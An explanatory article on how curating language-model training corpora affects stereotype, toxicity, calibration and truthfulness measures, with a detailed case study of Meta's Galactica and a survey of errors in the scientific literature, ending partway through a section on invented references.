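# Effects of training-corpus curation on bias and calibration in language models

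## How training text is selected and how its effects are measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and its training corpus is the text it learns from. Developers curate this corpus by filtering out documents, admitting only certain sources, or changing how much of the text comes from each source. These choices can affect the model's social and political bias, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how easily false or misleading text influences it.

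The corpus has its effect mainly during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The sentences aren't labeled for truth or fairness, so the procedure treats a hoax the same way as an encyclopedia entry. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training on example answers and human preferences.

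### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a small gardening site publishes a page on pruning apple trees, and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, saves a copy. The page is now one of the 252.6 billion documents from which the Allen Institute for AI built most of the corpus for its open model Olmo 3. The institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives document counts for nearly every step that follows.

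A program first extracts the main text and discards the page's code. Simple rules then remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies each page's language and keeps only English pages. The order varies between developers. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another web corpus, puts the language check right after extraction and keeps pages whose English score exceeds 0.5. For Olmo 3, the rules and the language check left 38.8 billion documents, presumably including the pruning page.

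The next step is deduplication. If other sites have copied the pruning page word for word, the software matches the copies by a short computed fingerprint and keeps one. Removing these exact copies cut the Olmo 3 pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents. A looser comparison then finds near-copies, such as versions that differ only in a header or footer, and keeps the one with the latest crawl date. A last pass cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, typically boilerplate, while leaving at least one occurrence in the corpus. That pass removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents. After deduplication, how often a claim appears in the corpus is a poor guide to how often it appears on the web.

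A quality classifier then scores the page. The Olmo developers trained theirs to distinguish ordinary web text from a preferred set, which contained plain-language explanations from an online forum and collections of instructions and chats with AI assistants. A high score therefore means that the page resembles a helpful answer, not that anyone has checked its pruning advice. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) gives the same warning about its own experiments, in which "quality" and "toxic" refer to classifier scores rather than human judgments.

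The score also determines whether the pruning page is left out of the corpus, included once, or repeated. The Olmo developers sorted documents into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality bands. They dropped the lowest bands and repeated the highest up to seven times. In one illustrative setting, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times.

Mixing is the final step. To choose the proportions, the developers trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters (adjustable weights), each on a different blend, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark results from the blend. They then chose the blend with the best predicted results, within limits on how often any text could repeat. It contains a much larger share of science, mathematics and software text than the raw web does. In the final corpus, web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%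 and computer code 6.9%, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. The developers chose the blend using benchmarks for question answering, mathematics and code, and used no measure of bias or calibration.

Many developers also apply a toxicity filter, which removes text that a classifier scores as abusive or obscene. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, describe a usual order of quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering, but they found no generally accepted pipeline.

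### Admitting only listed sources

A developer can instead start with a list of acceptable sources, such as journals, textbooks and encyclopedias. According to figures that Longpre and colleagues collected, Google's early model BERT was trained only on Wikipedia (76%) and books (24%), and academic text made up 84% of the corpus for Galactica, another language model.

Filters select documents by their surface features. Choosing text from a list of sources relies instead on the judgment of editors and peer reviewers, who at least sometimes check whether a statement is true, which no step in the web pipeline does. However, the resulting corpus inherits their mistakes and blind spots and excludes most informal writing. Their standards also vary, and peer reviewers often disagree about the quality of the same paper.

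In practice the two approaches overlap. OpenAI trained the quality classifier for GPT-3 (2020) on Wikipedia, books and a set of selected web pages, and Meta trained the one for LLaMA on pages that Wikipedia cites. Such a classifier accepts web pages that resemble a listed source. Listed sources also need cleaning. The Olmo developers gathered 238 million PDFs by starting their crawler from academic sites, and kept 108 million after extracting text, removing duplicates and private information, and applying rule-based checks.

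### Three kinds of bias and the scoring of toxicity

"Bias" covers several measurements, and one can change without the others changing. Researchers measure stereotype preference by testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence about another group. Toxic output is abusive or obscene text that the model produces, usually in reply to prompts that invite it. Political stance is a tendency to favour one side on contested questions, which researchers estimate from the model's answers to policy statements. A toxicity filter targets abusive wording, so it does not catch a polite partisan essay, and a model that never swears can still associate nurses with women and engineers with men.

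Much of the evidence on filtering relies on a single tool, Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 29 used it to filter pretraining text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no help with migration.

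Perspective has several known biases. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they name an identity. The tool over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and it misses hateful text that requires background knowledge to recognize. It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective scores text without its context, so it cannot distinguish an insult from a quotation of one. It also scores only the first 501 characters of any input, so if a filter submitted whole documents, each would be scored only on its opening lines.

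Jigsaw's toxicity scores are hard to interpret. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the text is worse than one scoring 0.5. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. It also retrained the scoring model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The same update changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

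Another problem arises when the same tool filters the corpus and evaluates the model. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the filter removes that dialect from the training data. The model then produces less of it, so its Perspective scores improve. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. The problem applies to the experiments of Longpre and colleagues, who used Perspective both to filter training text and to count toxic continuations. As a partial check, they separately tested how well each model recognises toxic language on three datasets built for that purpose. Still, their counts of toxic output are safest to read as changes in what Perspective flags.

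### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, which is that a fraction p of all predictions with confidence p should be correct. For example, about 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be right.

With a finite number of answers, researchers sort them into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted average of the gaps:

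ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, accuracy_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and confidence_b is their average confidence. Take ten invented answers and bins 0.1 wide:

| Bin | Confidence of each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 right, 0.94 wrong, 0.92 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.080 |
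| 0.7–0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.74 wrong, 0.73 right | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.3 × 0.083 = 0.025 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.48 right, 0.45 right, 0.42 wrong | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.3 × 0.217 = 0.065 |

The sum is 0.17. On average, confidence and accuracy lie 17 percentage points apart.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On the same ten answers, the model is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest. Its average confidence over all ten is 0.74 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its net overconfidence is only 0.04. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Halving their width raises the ECE of these answers from 0.17 to about 0.23. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their binning.

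A model can also have a perfect ECE when its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.70, its ECE would be zero, but a user would not know which seven answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point in general form. Studies therefore often add a ranking measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.62 for the answers in the table, and would be 0.50, or chance level, if every answer had a confidence of 0.70.

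A test's difficulty affects how overconfident a model appears, which complicates comparisons between models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on a range of tests. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in people. One explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little when questions get harder. A corpus that teaches a model more facts makes a given test easier, so the model may look less overconfident even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

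A model's confidence in an answer can be measured from its token probabilities or by asking the model how sure it is. The first method multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually with a correction for length. The two measures can disagree, and the token score also depends on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of context reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE. The effect was weaker in base models, but anyone comparing two corpora still has to measure token probabilities in the same context for both.

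### Susceptibility to false text

False text can affect a model through its training corpus or its prompt. Training on false text changes the model's weights, so the effect can appear in any later conversation, with nothing visible to the user that explains it. False text in the prompt, such as a misleading web page that an assistant retrieves, leaves the weights unchanged and affects the model only while the text remains in the context window.

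False text in training and false text in the prompt require different tests. For false text in training, researchers need a matched control, a second model trained identically except for the false passages. They question both models with no false passage in the prompt. For false text in the prompt, researchers need only one model. They ask it the same questions with and without a misleading passage and count how many right answers turn wrong. Only questions the model can answer without the passage count, so a model that can answer more questions has more answers that could turn wrong. A model that resists one kind of false text may not resist the other. For example, a clean corpus might leave few falsehoods in the weights but make the model more likely to accept whatever appears in the prompt, because it was trained on little unreliable text.

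False text also differs from gibberish. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) mixed random strings and documents with scrambled word order into web text, and found that sufficiently large models performed well despite both. They name non-factual text that looks just like good text as a plausible source of real harm.

### Four kinds of study and their confounds

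Comparing finished models is the easiest way to study a corpus, but it gives the weakest evidence about causes. Two companies' models differ in size, design and post-training as well as in their corpora, so a difference in bias or calibration can't be attributed to the corpus alone. In one test from the study by Michael and colleagues, a model guesses the age at which a person will die and estimates the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. DeepSeek-V3 had an ECE of 0.124 on this test and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.031, though their guesses were almost equally good. Both were built on the same base model, so a fourfold difference in calibration can appear without any change to the pretraining corpus.

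Training models from scratch on different corpora gives much stronger evidence of a corpus's effects. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. Each corpus differed from the baseline in one respect: when the text was collected, how strictly it was filtered, or which sources it included. They then gave every model the same additional training for the benchmark tasks, so any systematic difference had to come from pretraining.

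A filtered corpus differs from the original in more than the one respect being tested. It is also smaller, and the usual baseline in these experiments was the whole unfiltered corpus. A stricter control would drop the same amount of text at random. Filtering also changes topic coverage. Books contained the most toxic documents, according to the classifier, and also the most readable ones, so a toxicity threshold may remove some literature along with abuse. A change in the model could then come from the missing subject matter.

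Model size is harder to control, because few groups can afford to repeat such experiments at full scale. Mohri and colleagues trained models of many sizes on filtered and unfiltered web text. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text did worse than those trained on four of the five filtered versions, however long training continued. From 330 million parameters upwards, with enough training, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five. The study measured how well the models predicted text, so the reversal is not direct evidence about bias or calibration, but it does make it risky to judge a filter for large models by its results on small ones.

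In continued pretraining, researchers take an existing model and train it further on the text in question, which uses a small fraction of the compute of a full run. Any further training changes the model, so they need a control here as well. The standard test in *Olmo 3* compares one copy of a model trained on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset plus 5 billion tokens of web text with another copy trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. When the candidate dataset was a set of quiz questions made from forum posts, the first copy scored three points higher on a broad knowledge test. The developers measured gains in mathematics against the model before the extra training, so those figures combine the effect of the new text with the effect of more training. Even a well-controlled result shows only how text added late in training affects one particular model. The same text spread through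 the corpus from the beginning might have a different effect.

Small synthetic corpora give researchers the most control over training text. Researchers write a program that generates, for example, biographies of invented people, so they know exactly which facts appear, how often, and how many are false. They can also set the monofact rate, the share of fact occurrences that belong to facts appearing exactly once, which nobody can measure precisely in real web text. Such an experiment can show that a mechanism exists and how it responds when one quantity changes, but not how large the effect is in a model trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary prose, where the same fact is worded in many ways and errors rarely follow a simple rule.

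Post-training can mask a corpus effect in any of these designs, and it is well known to harm calibration. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, and training on instructions and human preferences makes their calibration worse even as accuracy improves. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the stated confidence of preference-trained models can be more reliable than their token probabilities. A fair comparison is therefore between base models, or between models that went through identical post-training. Developers could publish calibration results for their base models but seldom do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in recent technical reports and model cards from nine model families, including Olmo 3, whose corpus is among the best documented.

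## Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a family of language models with up to 120 billion parameters, trained mostly on scientific papers. Galactica is still the best-documented test of a mostly academic corpus, because its developers published the make-up of the corpus along with scores for stereotypes, toxic output and truthfulness. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that models may copy misinformation and stereotypes from uncurated web text, and that this is a particular problem in science. They wanted to know whether a large model trained on a deliberately chosen corpus could work well.

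### The corpus and what it left out

The corpus contains 106 billion tokens, and papers supply 83% of them. Code from academic projects adds 6.9%, reference works 6.5%, scientific databases 2.0% and web pages from Common Crawl 1.0%. For the web pages, the developers used a classifier to find scientific sites, checked its choices by hand and kept about 200 domains. They also took PDFs from university sites. Wikipedia provides about 5 billion tokens, or roughly 5% of the total, about a hundred times its share in Olmo 3. The developers trained the model for slightly more than four passes through the corpus.

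Meta advertised that Galactica was trained on 48 million papers, but the corpus contains only the abstracts of about 40 million of these, because their full text was not open access. The other 8 million or so papers are included in full and supply nearly 90% of the tokens from papers.

The developers filtered one large source, the full-text collection of the search engine Semantic Scholar, much more strictly than the rest. Citing concerns about quality, they dropped all its papers in psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology. They also dropped journals with words such as "law", "politics" or "religion" in their names, papers not in English, and journals that averaged less than about one citation per paper.

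The excluded fields are where academics write most about race, religion, class and gender. Leaving them out removes some prejudiced text, but also much of the research on prejudice. The corpus still included some discussion of social groups, in Wikipedia and the medical literature, but the exclusion probably left gaps in what the model knows. On a standard set of multiple-choice exams, Galactica trailed Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind, by 4 points in college physics (42% against 46%) and by 23 points in world religions (65% against 88%).

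### Stereotype scores

Taylor and colleagues compared the largest Galactica model with two general models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (a version of GPT-3) and Meta's own OPT-175B. One of their tests was CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs written by crowd workers. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but one expresses a stereotype more strongly. An invented example is "The old man could not work the phone" and "The young man could not work the phone". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is neutral.

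| Category | Galactica 120B | OPT-175B | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 51.6 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| Gender | 51.9 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| Physical appearance | 58.7 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
| Race | 59.9 | 68.6 | 64.7 |
| Socioeconomic status | 65.7 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| Disability | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Religion | 67.6 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| Age | 69.0 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| Sexual orientation | 77.4 | 78.6 | 76.2 |
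| All pairs | 60.5 | 69.5 | 67.2 |

Galactica's overall score is about seven points closer to neutral than text-davinci-002's and nine points closer than OPT-175B's. With 1,508 pairs, gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. Galactica is almost neutral on gender and nationality.

Scores did not improve in two categories, age and sexual orientation. Galactica had the worst score of the three models on age and the middle score on sexual orientation. Both categories are small, with 87 and 84 pairs respectively. On sexual orientation, each model differs from the next by a single pair, so the ranking means little, but all three favoured the stereotype in more than three quarters of the pairs, and the academic corpus made no visible difference.

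StereoSet, the other stereotype test, covers profession, gender, religion and race. Each item offers a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model finds a meaningful sentence more probable than the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it finds the stereotyped sentence more probable than the anti-stereotyped one. A combined score, ICAT, rewards a high LMS and an SS near 50:

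ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A perfect model scores 100, one that always favours the stereotype scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores 50. Galactica scored 65.6, against 60.8 for text-davinci-002 and 60.0 for OPT-175B. Its advantage comes almost entirely from its stereotype score, which was 56.2, against 60.8 for text-davinci-002 and 59.9 for OPT-175B. Its language modelling score of 75.0 was almost the same as OPT-175B's 74.8 and lower than text-davinci-002's 77.6.

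A model that handles everyday English badly will choose almost at random between two everyday sentences, which pushes its stereotype score towards 50. Galactica read little everyday English, so its good stereotype scores could have come from this weakness. StereoSet's language modelling score, which has no equivalent in CrowS-Pairs, helps to rule this out. Galactica separated sensible sentences from irrelevant ones as well as OPT-175B did, and still showed less preference for stereotypes.

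Blodgett and colleagues examined the sentence pairs in both tests in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021) and found many that don't express a recognisable stereotype, or that differ in more than the group they name. Strong prejudices in opposite directions can also cancel out across pairs and produce a score of 50. CrowS-Pairs was designed for models that fill in blanks, and its original scoring compares only the words that the two sentences share. Researchers usually score models that predict the next token, such as Galactica, on the whole sentence, so a model may assign a higher probability to a sentence merely because it names a group that its corpus mentions more often. A scientific corpus mentions groups at different rates from the web, and this alone could change some scores.

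### Toxic continuations

Taylor and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations for each of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API. Galactica's continuations were much less toxic than those of the other models, even after highly toxic prompts.

The developers describe no use of Perspective in building the corpus, so this result avoids the circular evaluation that affects many filtering studies. Perspective's other weaknesses still apply. A model trained mostly on journal articles will tend to continue a prompt in a sober tone, which gets a low toxicity score even when the content is dangerous.

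### How much of the difference comes from the corpus

Taylor and colleagues attribute the lower stereotype scores to the corpus. They say that OPT-175B learned from a large amount of Reddit conversation, and that stereotypes and discriminatory text are probably rarer in scientific writing. This explanation is plausible, and the results of all three tests of bias and toxicity are consistent with it. But Taylor and colleagues did not measure how often stereotypes appear in either corpus or train a matched control model.

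Galactica is also smaller than OPT-175B. OpenAI had further trained text-davinci-002 on instructions and had not disclosed its size. Galactica's corpus included about 358 million tokens of worked tasks, such as exam questions with answers, which general corpora of the time did not include in this form. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of these tasks from that of the scientific text. They published stereotype scores only for the largest Galactica model, so their results don't show whether the advantage holds at smaller sizes.

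Even if the corpus is responsible, it's unclear which part of its curation caused the effect. The corpus had less abuse and casual prejudice than the web, but it also had less writing about social groups overall. A model could score close to neutral because it learned balanced associations or because it learned few associations. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a second model with the excluded social science added back.

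### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. Its designers wrote questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In the version that Taylor and colleagues used, each question comes with several answers, one of which is true. The model gets the question right if it gives the true answer a higher probability than any other.

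The largest Galactica model got 26% right, against 21% for OPT-175B and 19% for BLOOM, another large general model. Most questions offer four or five answers, so random guessing would score between 20% and 25%. OPT-175B and BLOOM therefore did no better than guessing, and Galactica did only slightly better. Its lead over OPT-175B is about 40 questions. The three smallest Galactica models each scored 19%, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 24%.

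Taylor and colleagues concluded that, since their corpus was curated, "data alone does not cause language models to struggle at this task." The low score shows that this corpus was not enough to produce a truthful model. But the other models' corpora could still have caused their failures, because models can fail the test for different reasons. Web text may repeat the misconception about knuckle-cracking thousands of times, while a corpus of papers may contain neither the misconception nor a plain correction, because journal articles seldom discuss the subject and the developers had excluded many journals on law and business. Models trained on either corpus would score near chance.

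The result was similar on the task closest to TruthfulQA in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The task tests whether a model can tell true statements from popular misconceptions. Galactica scored 58.0% and OPT-175B scored 57.5%, although Galactica was the stronger model overall. It averaged 48.7% over 57 BIG-bench tasks, most of them unrelated to science, against 43.4% for OPT-175B.

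TruthfulQA is a flawed measure of truthfulness. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer to nearly four in five questions from the answer choices alone, because the true answers tend to be worded differently from the false ones. A small gap between two models' scores may therefore partly reflect how they respond to wording.

### Citations and invented papers

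The most direct evidence about false statements comes from Galactica's citations. The developers marked every citation in the corpus with special tokens so that the model could learn to supply a reference at any point in a text. When they gave the largest model passages from unseen papers, it predicted the right reference 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a search system they had tuned for the same task.

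Galactica's wrong citation predictions leaned towards well-known papers. The developers counted the citations in the corpus to each predicted reference and each correct one, then compared the two distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap shrank as the models grew, but the largest model still favoured popular papers. Ross Taylor, who led the project, told the researcher and writer Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had worried about a "rich get richer" effect, in which a writing tool adds citations to papers that already have many. Taylor also said that the model sometimes cited a general review paper when it lacked a specific one.

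A smaller experiment shows how often the model invented references. The developers asked a version with 6.7 billion parameters for the paper that introduced a given machine-learning method or dataset, and grouped the answers by how often the corpus cites the correct paper. This table gives part of the results:

| Times the corpus cites the correct paper | Methods: correct | Methods: invented | Datasets: correct | Datasets: invented |
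|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 13.8% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 36.8% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 6.1% |

The remaining answers were wrong but not invented, so they presumably named real but unsuitable papers. Although the references in the corpus came from real scholarly work, the model invented more than half its answers when it had seen the correct one only once. Even in a corpus of mostly reliable text, accuracy depended heavily on how often a fact appeared.

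The developers also trained a version that identified papers by code numbers instead of titles. When the corpus cited a method's paper only once, the share of invented references fell from 54.5% to 3.5%, but the share of correct ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.8%. The change mostly replaced invented references with real but incorrect ones, so a low rate of invention does not by itself show that a model cites accurately.

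The developers' model card, a short document released with the model, also warns that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent hallucination, especially about less cited concepts (Hugging Face, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*).

None of these tests measures calibration, and Taylor and colleagues report no expected calibration error. Their closest result is on Known Unknowns, a BIG-bench task of 46 questions, some with no known answer. For each, the model chooses between a specific answer and "unknown". The largest Galactica model got 19 right and OPT-175B got 24, while random choice would average 23. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance. The result gives no sign that academic text taught the model to recognize what it doesn't know, but the test is too small to show that it didn't.

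### The public demo

Meta put a demo of Galactica online on November 15, 2022, and took it down two days later. Users could enter a topic and receive a wiki article, literature review or research paper about it, and they soon found that the model would write on anything. Press reports in the AI Incident Database (2022) describe an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and another report there mentions a history of bears in space.

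Scientists were more worried about errors that were harder to spot. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested the demo on subjects he knew and wrote that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." According to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*, some citations credited real researchers with papers that don't exist. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, academics who asked the demo about their own fields found that it used the right terms but confused the details of related algorithms. They suspected that the corpus contributed to the demo's tone of certainty, because published research favours positive results.

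Vice reported that the demo also returned nothing for some legitimate searches, including "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". Meta had added a filter to the demo that blocked these searches, so the empty results are not evidence about the corpus. Taylor later told Lambert that the team had wanted to stop offensive output, and that the false positives also offended people.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that critics had been "casually misusing" the demo. The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* (2022) quotes him telling one critic to read the toxicity and bias section of the Galactica paper. That section supports the claim that Galactica was less biased than comparable models, but it doesn't address Black's main complaint, that the model stated falsehoods in the style of science. The paper's results on TruthfulQA and invented citations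 fit Black's view better.

In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training text. The article gives no measurement to support this. Galactica's critics did not measure a hallucination rate either, since they chose their own prompts and shared the most striking failures.

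The computer scientist Andrew Ng took a position between the two sides. He wrote in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022) that the research was impressive, but that Meta should have assessed the likely harms more thoroughly before releasing the demo. He also pointed out that a model that makes up facts can still do well on its training objective.

Some of the demo's faults came from how Meta set it up. Taylor told Lambert that the team had raised the temperature to 0.7. A higher temperature makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Taylor said that the overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks", though with four warnings about hallucination (Willison, 2023, dates the post to November 15).

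OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica, and it was received much more warmly. Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, compare the two launches to a natural experiment in which the main difference was ChatGPT's post-training on human feedback. That difference may well explain why Galactica, a base model, so readily praised eating crushed glass. It explains less about the invented facts, because ChatGPT produced many of those too. The demo's temperature setting can't account for all of the invented references either, since the developers had already found them in their own tests.

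### Later models with scientific training

Research on later science models covers scientific ability more than bias or calibration. *SciDFM* (2024), for example, compares a new science model with two of the smaller Galactica models. Developers have tended to mix scientific text with other material. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 (2025) by continuing pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific, and Olmo 3 combines academic PDFs with a much larger amount of web text. Such mixtures can fill the gaps in everyday knowledge that held Galactica back, but they make the effect of the academic text harder to isolate. To measure that effect, a developer would need a matched control trained on the same amount of other text in place of the papers.

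## Skews and errors inside the scientific literature

A developer could take Galactica's approach further and train a model only on peer-reviewed papers. This would exclude most of the bad medical advice on the web. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) searched Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, for 12 disputed medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. The documents supporting these claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few were research papers.

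Leaving those documents out would probably change a model's answers. Among the sampled Dolma documents that took a position, 61% supported the claim that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer, and 66% supported the claim that magnets work against arthritis. The study tested three assistants whose pretraining corpora are public, and none of them denied either claim. The models' answers also tracked the share of documents supporting a claim more closely than the number, so corrections in the corpus seem to help. But scientific papers have faults too, and some are harder to remove than a bad web page.

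### Publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and researchers often don't submit studies that find none. Suppose 100 teams test a drug that does nothing. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about five will find an effect by chance. If journals publish those five studies and only five of the other 95, half of the published studies will favour a useless drug. A model that matched this literature perfectly would give the drug a 50% chance of working.

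If only ten of 100 studies on a question are published, filtering the corpus can't correct the resulting bias, because the ten papers may all be honest and competent and the other 90 studies are missing. A developer could add trial registries, which list studies before their results are known. It's unclear how much of this publication bias a language model picks up from its corpus.

### Retracted papers

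When a journal retracts a paper, copies of the original often remain in other archives and in corpora that developers have already built. Their text gives no sign that anything is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

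The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling an unretracted article retracted. In a comparison set of 34,070 unretracted articles, Thelwall counted only 28 false claims of retraction when the models were given titles and abstracts. The models seem to answer "not retracted" almost by default, which is a good guess for almost any paper. A model that always gave this answer would have been right about more than 99% of the articles in the two sets combined, so a high overall accuracy would hide a failure to recognize retracted articles.

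Retracted papers are the easiest of the literature's faults to fix before training, because retractions are public. However, removing a retracted paper doesn't remove the later papers, reviews and news stories that repeated its findings.

### Suspected paper-mill output

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell authorship to researchers who need publications. Retraction Watch, a non-profit that records retractions, had 64,457 entries in its database by June 2025. Of the retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, 5,657 were tagged as paper-mill products. The real number of paper-mill papers is probably much higher. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate it for cancer research in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*.

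A classifier trained on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones reached an accuracy of 91%. It then flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The flagged share rose steeply over the period, including in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

A flag means a paper's wording resembles that of known paper-mill products, which doesn't prove misconduct. If the classifier wrongly flagged a hypothetical 3% of genuine papers, more than 70,000 flags would be mistaken. About a third of the genuine examples came from four leading journals and another third from Sweden, Finland and Norway, so the classifier may partly have learned to separate routine from excellent work. Scancar and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole, though they expect cancer research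 to be worse than average.

Journal prestige and citation counts give a developer only limited protection against fake papers. Paper mills aim for prestigious journals, and they often cite their own products, which could help fake papers pass a minimum citation count like the one Galactica's developers used. A developer could use the classifier as a filter, but it flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, and filtering would also remove the genuine papers among them. Other researchers have planted falsehoods in a corpus to study how much false medical text it takes to change a model.

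### Invented references and AI-written papers

Since 2023, language models have also been adding errors to the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. The researchers searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then set aside entries that weren't academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, and a second search left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar.

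Some references fail such a search for ordinary reasons, such as a typing error or an obscure journal. The researchers therefore did not count every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched rate had been stable until late 2022, so they used that period as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Archive | Main content | Share of references invented |
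|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science and law | 1.91% |
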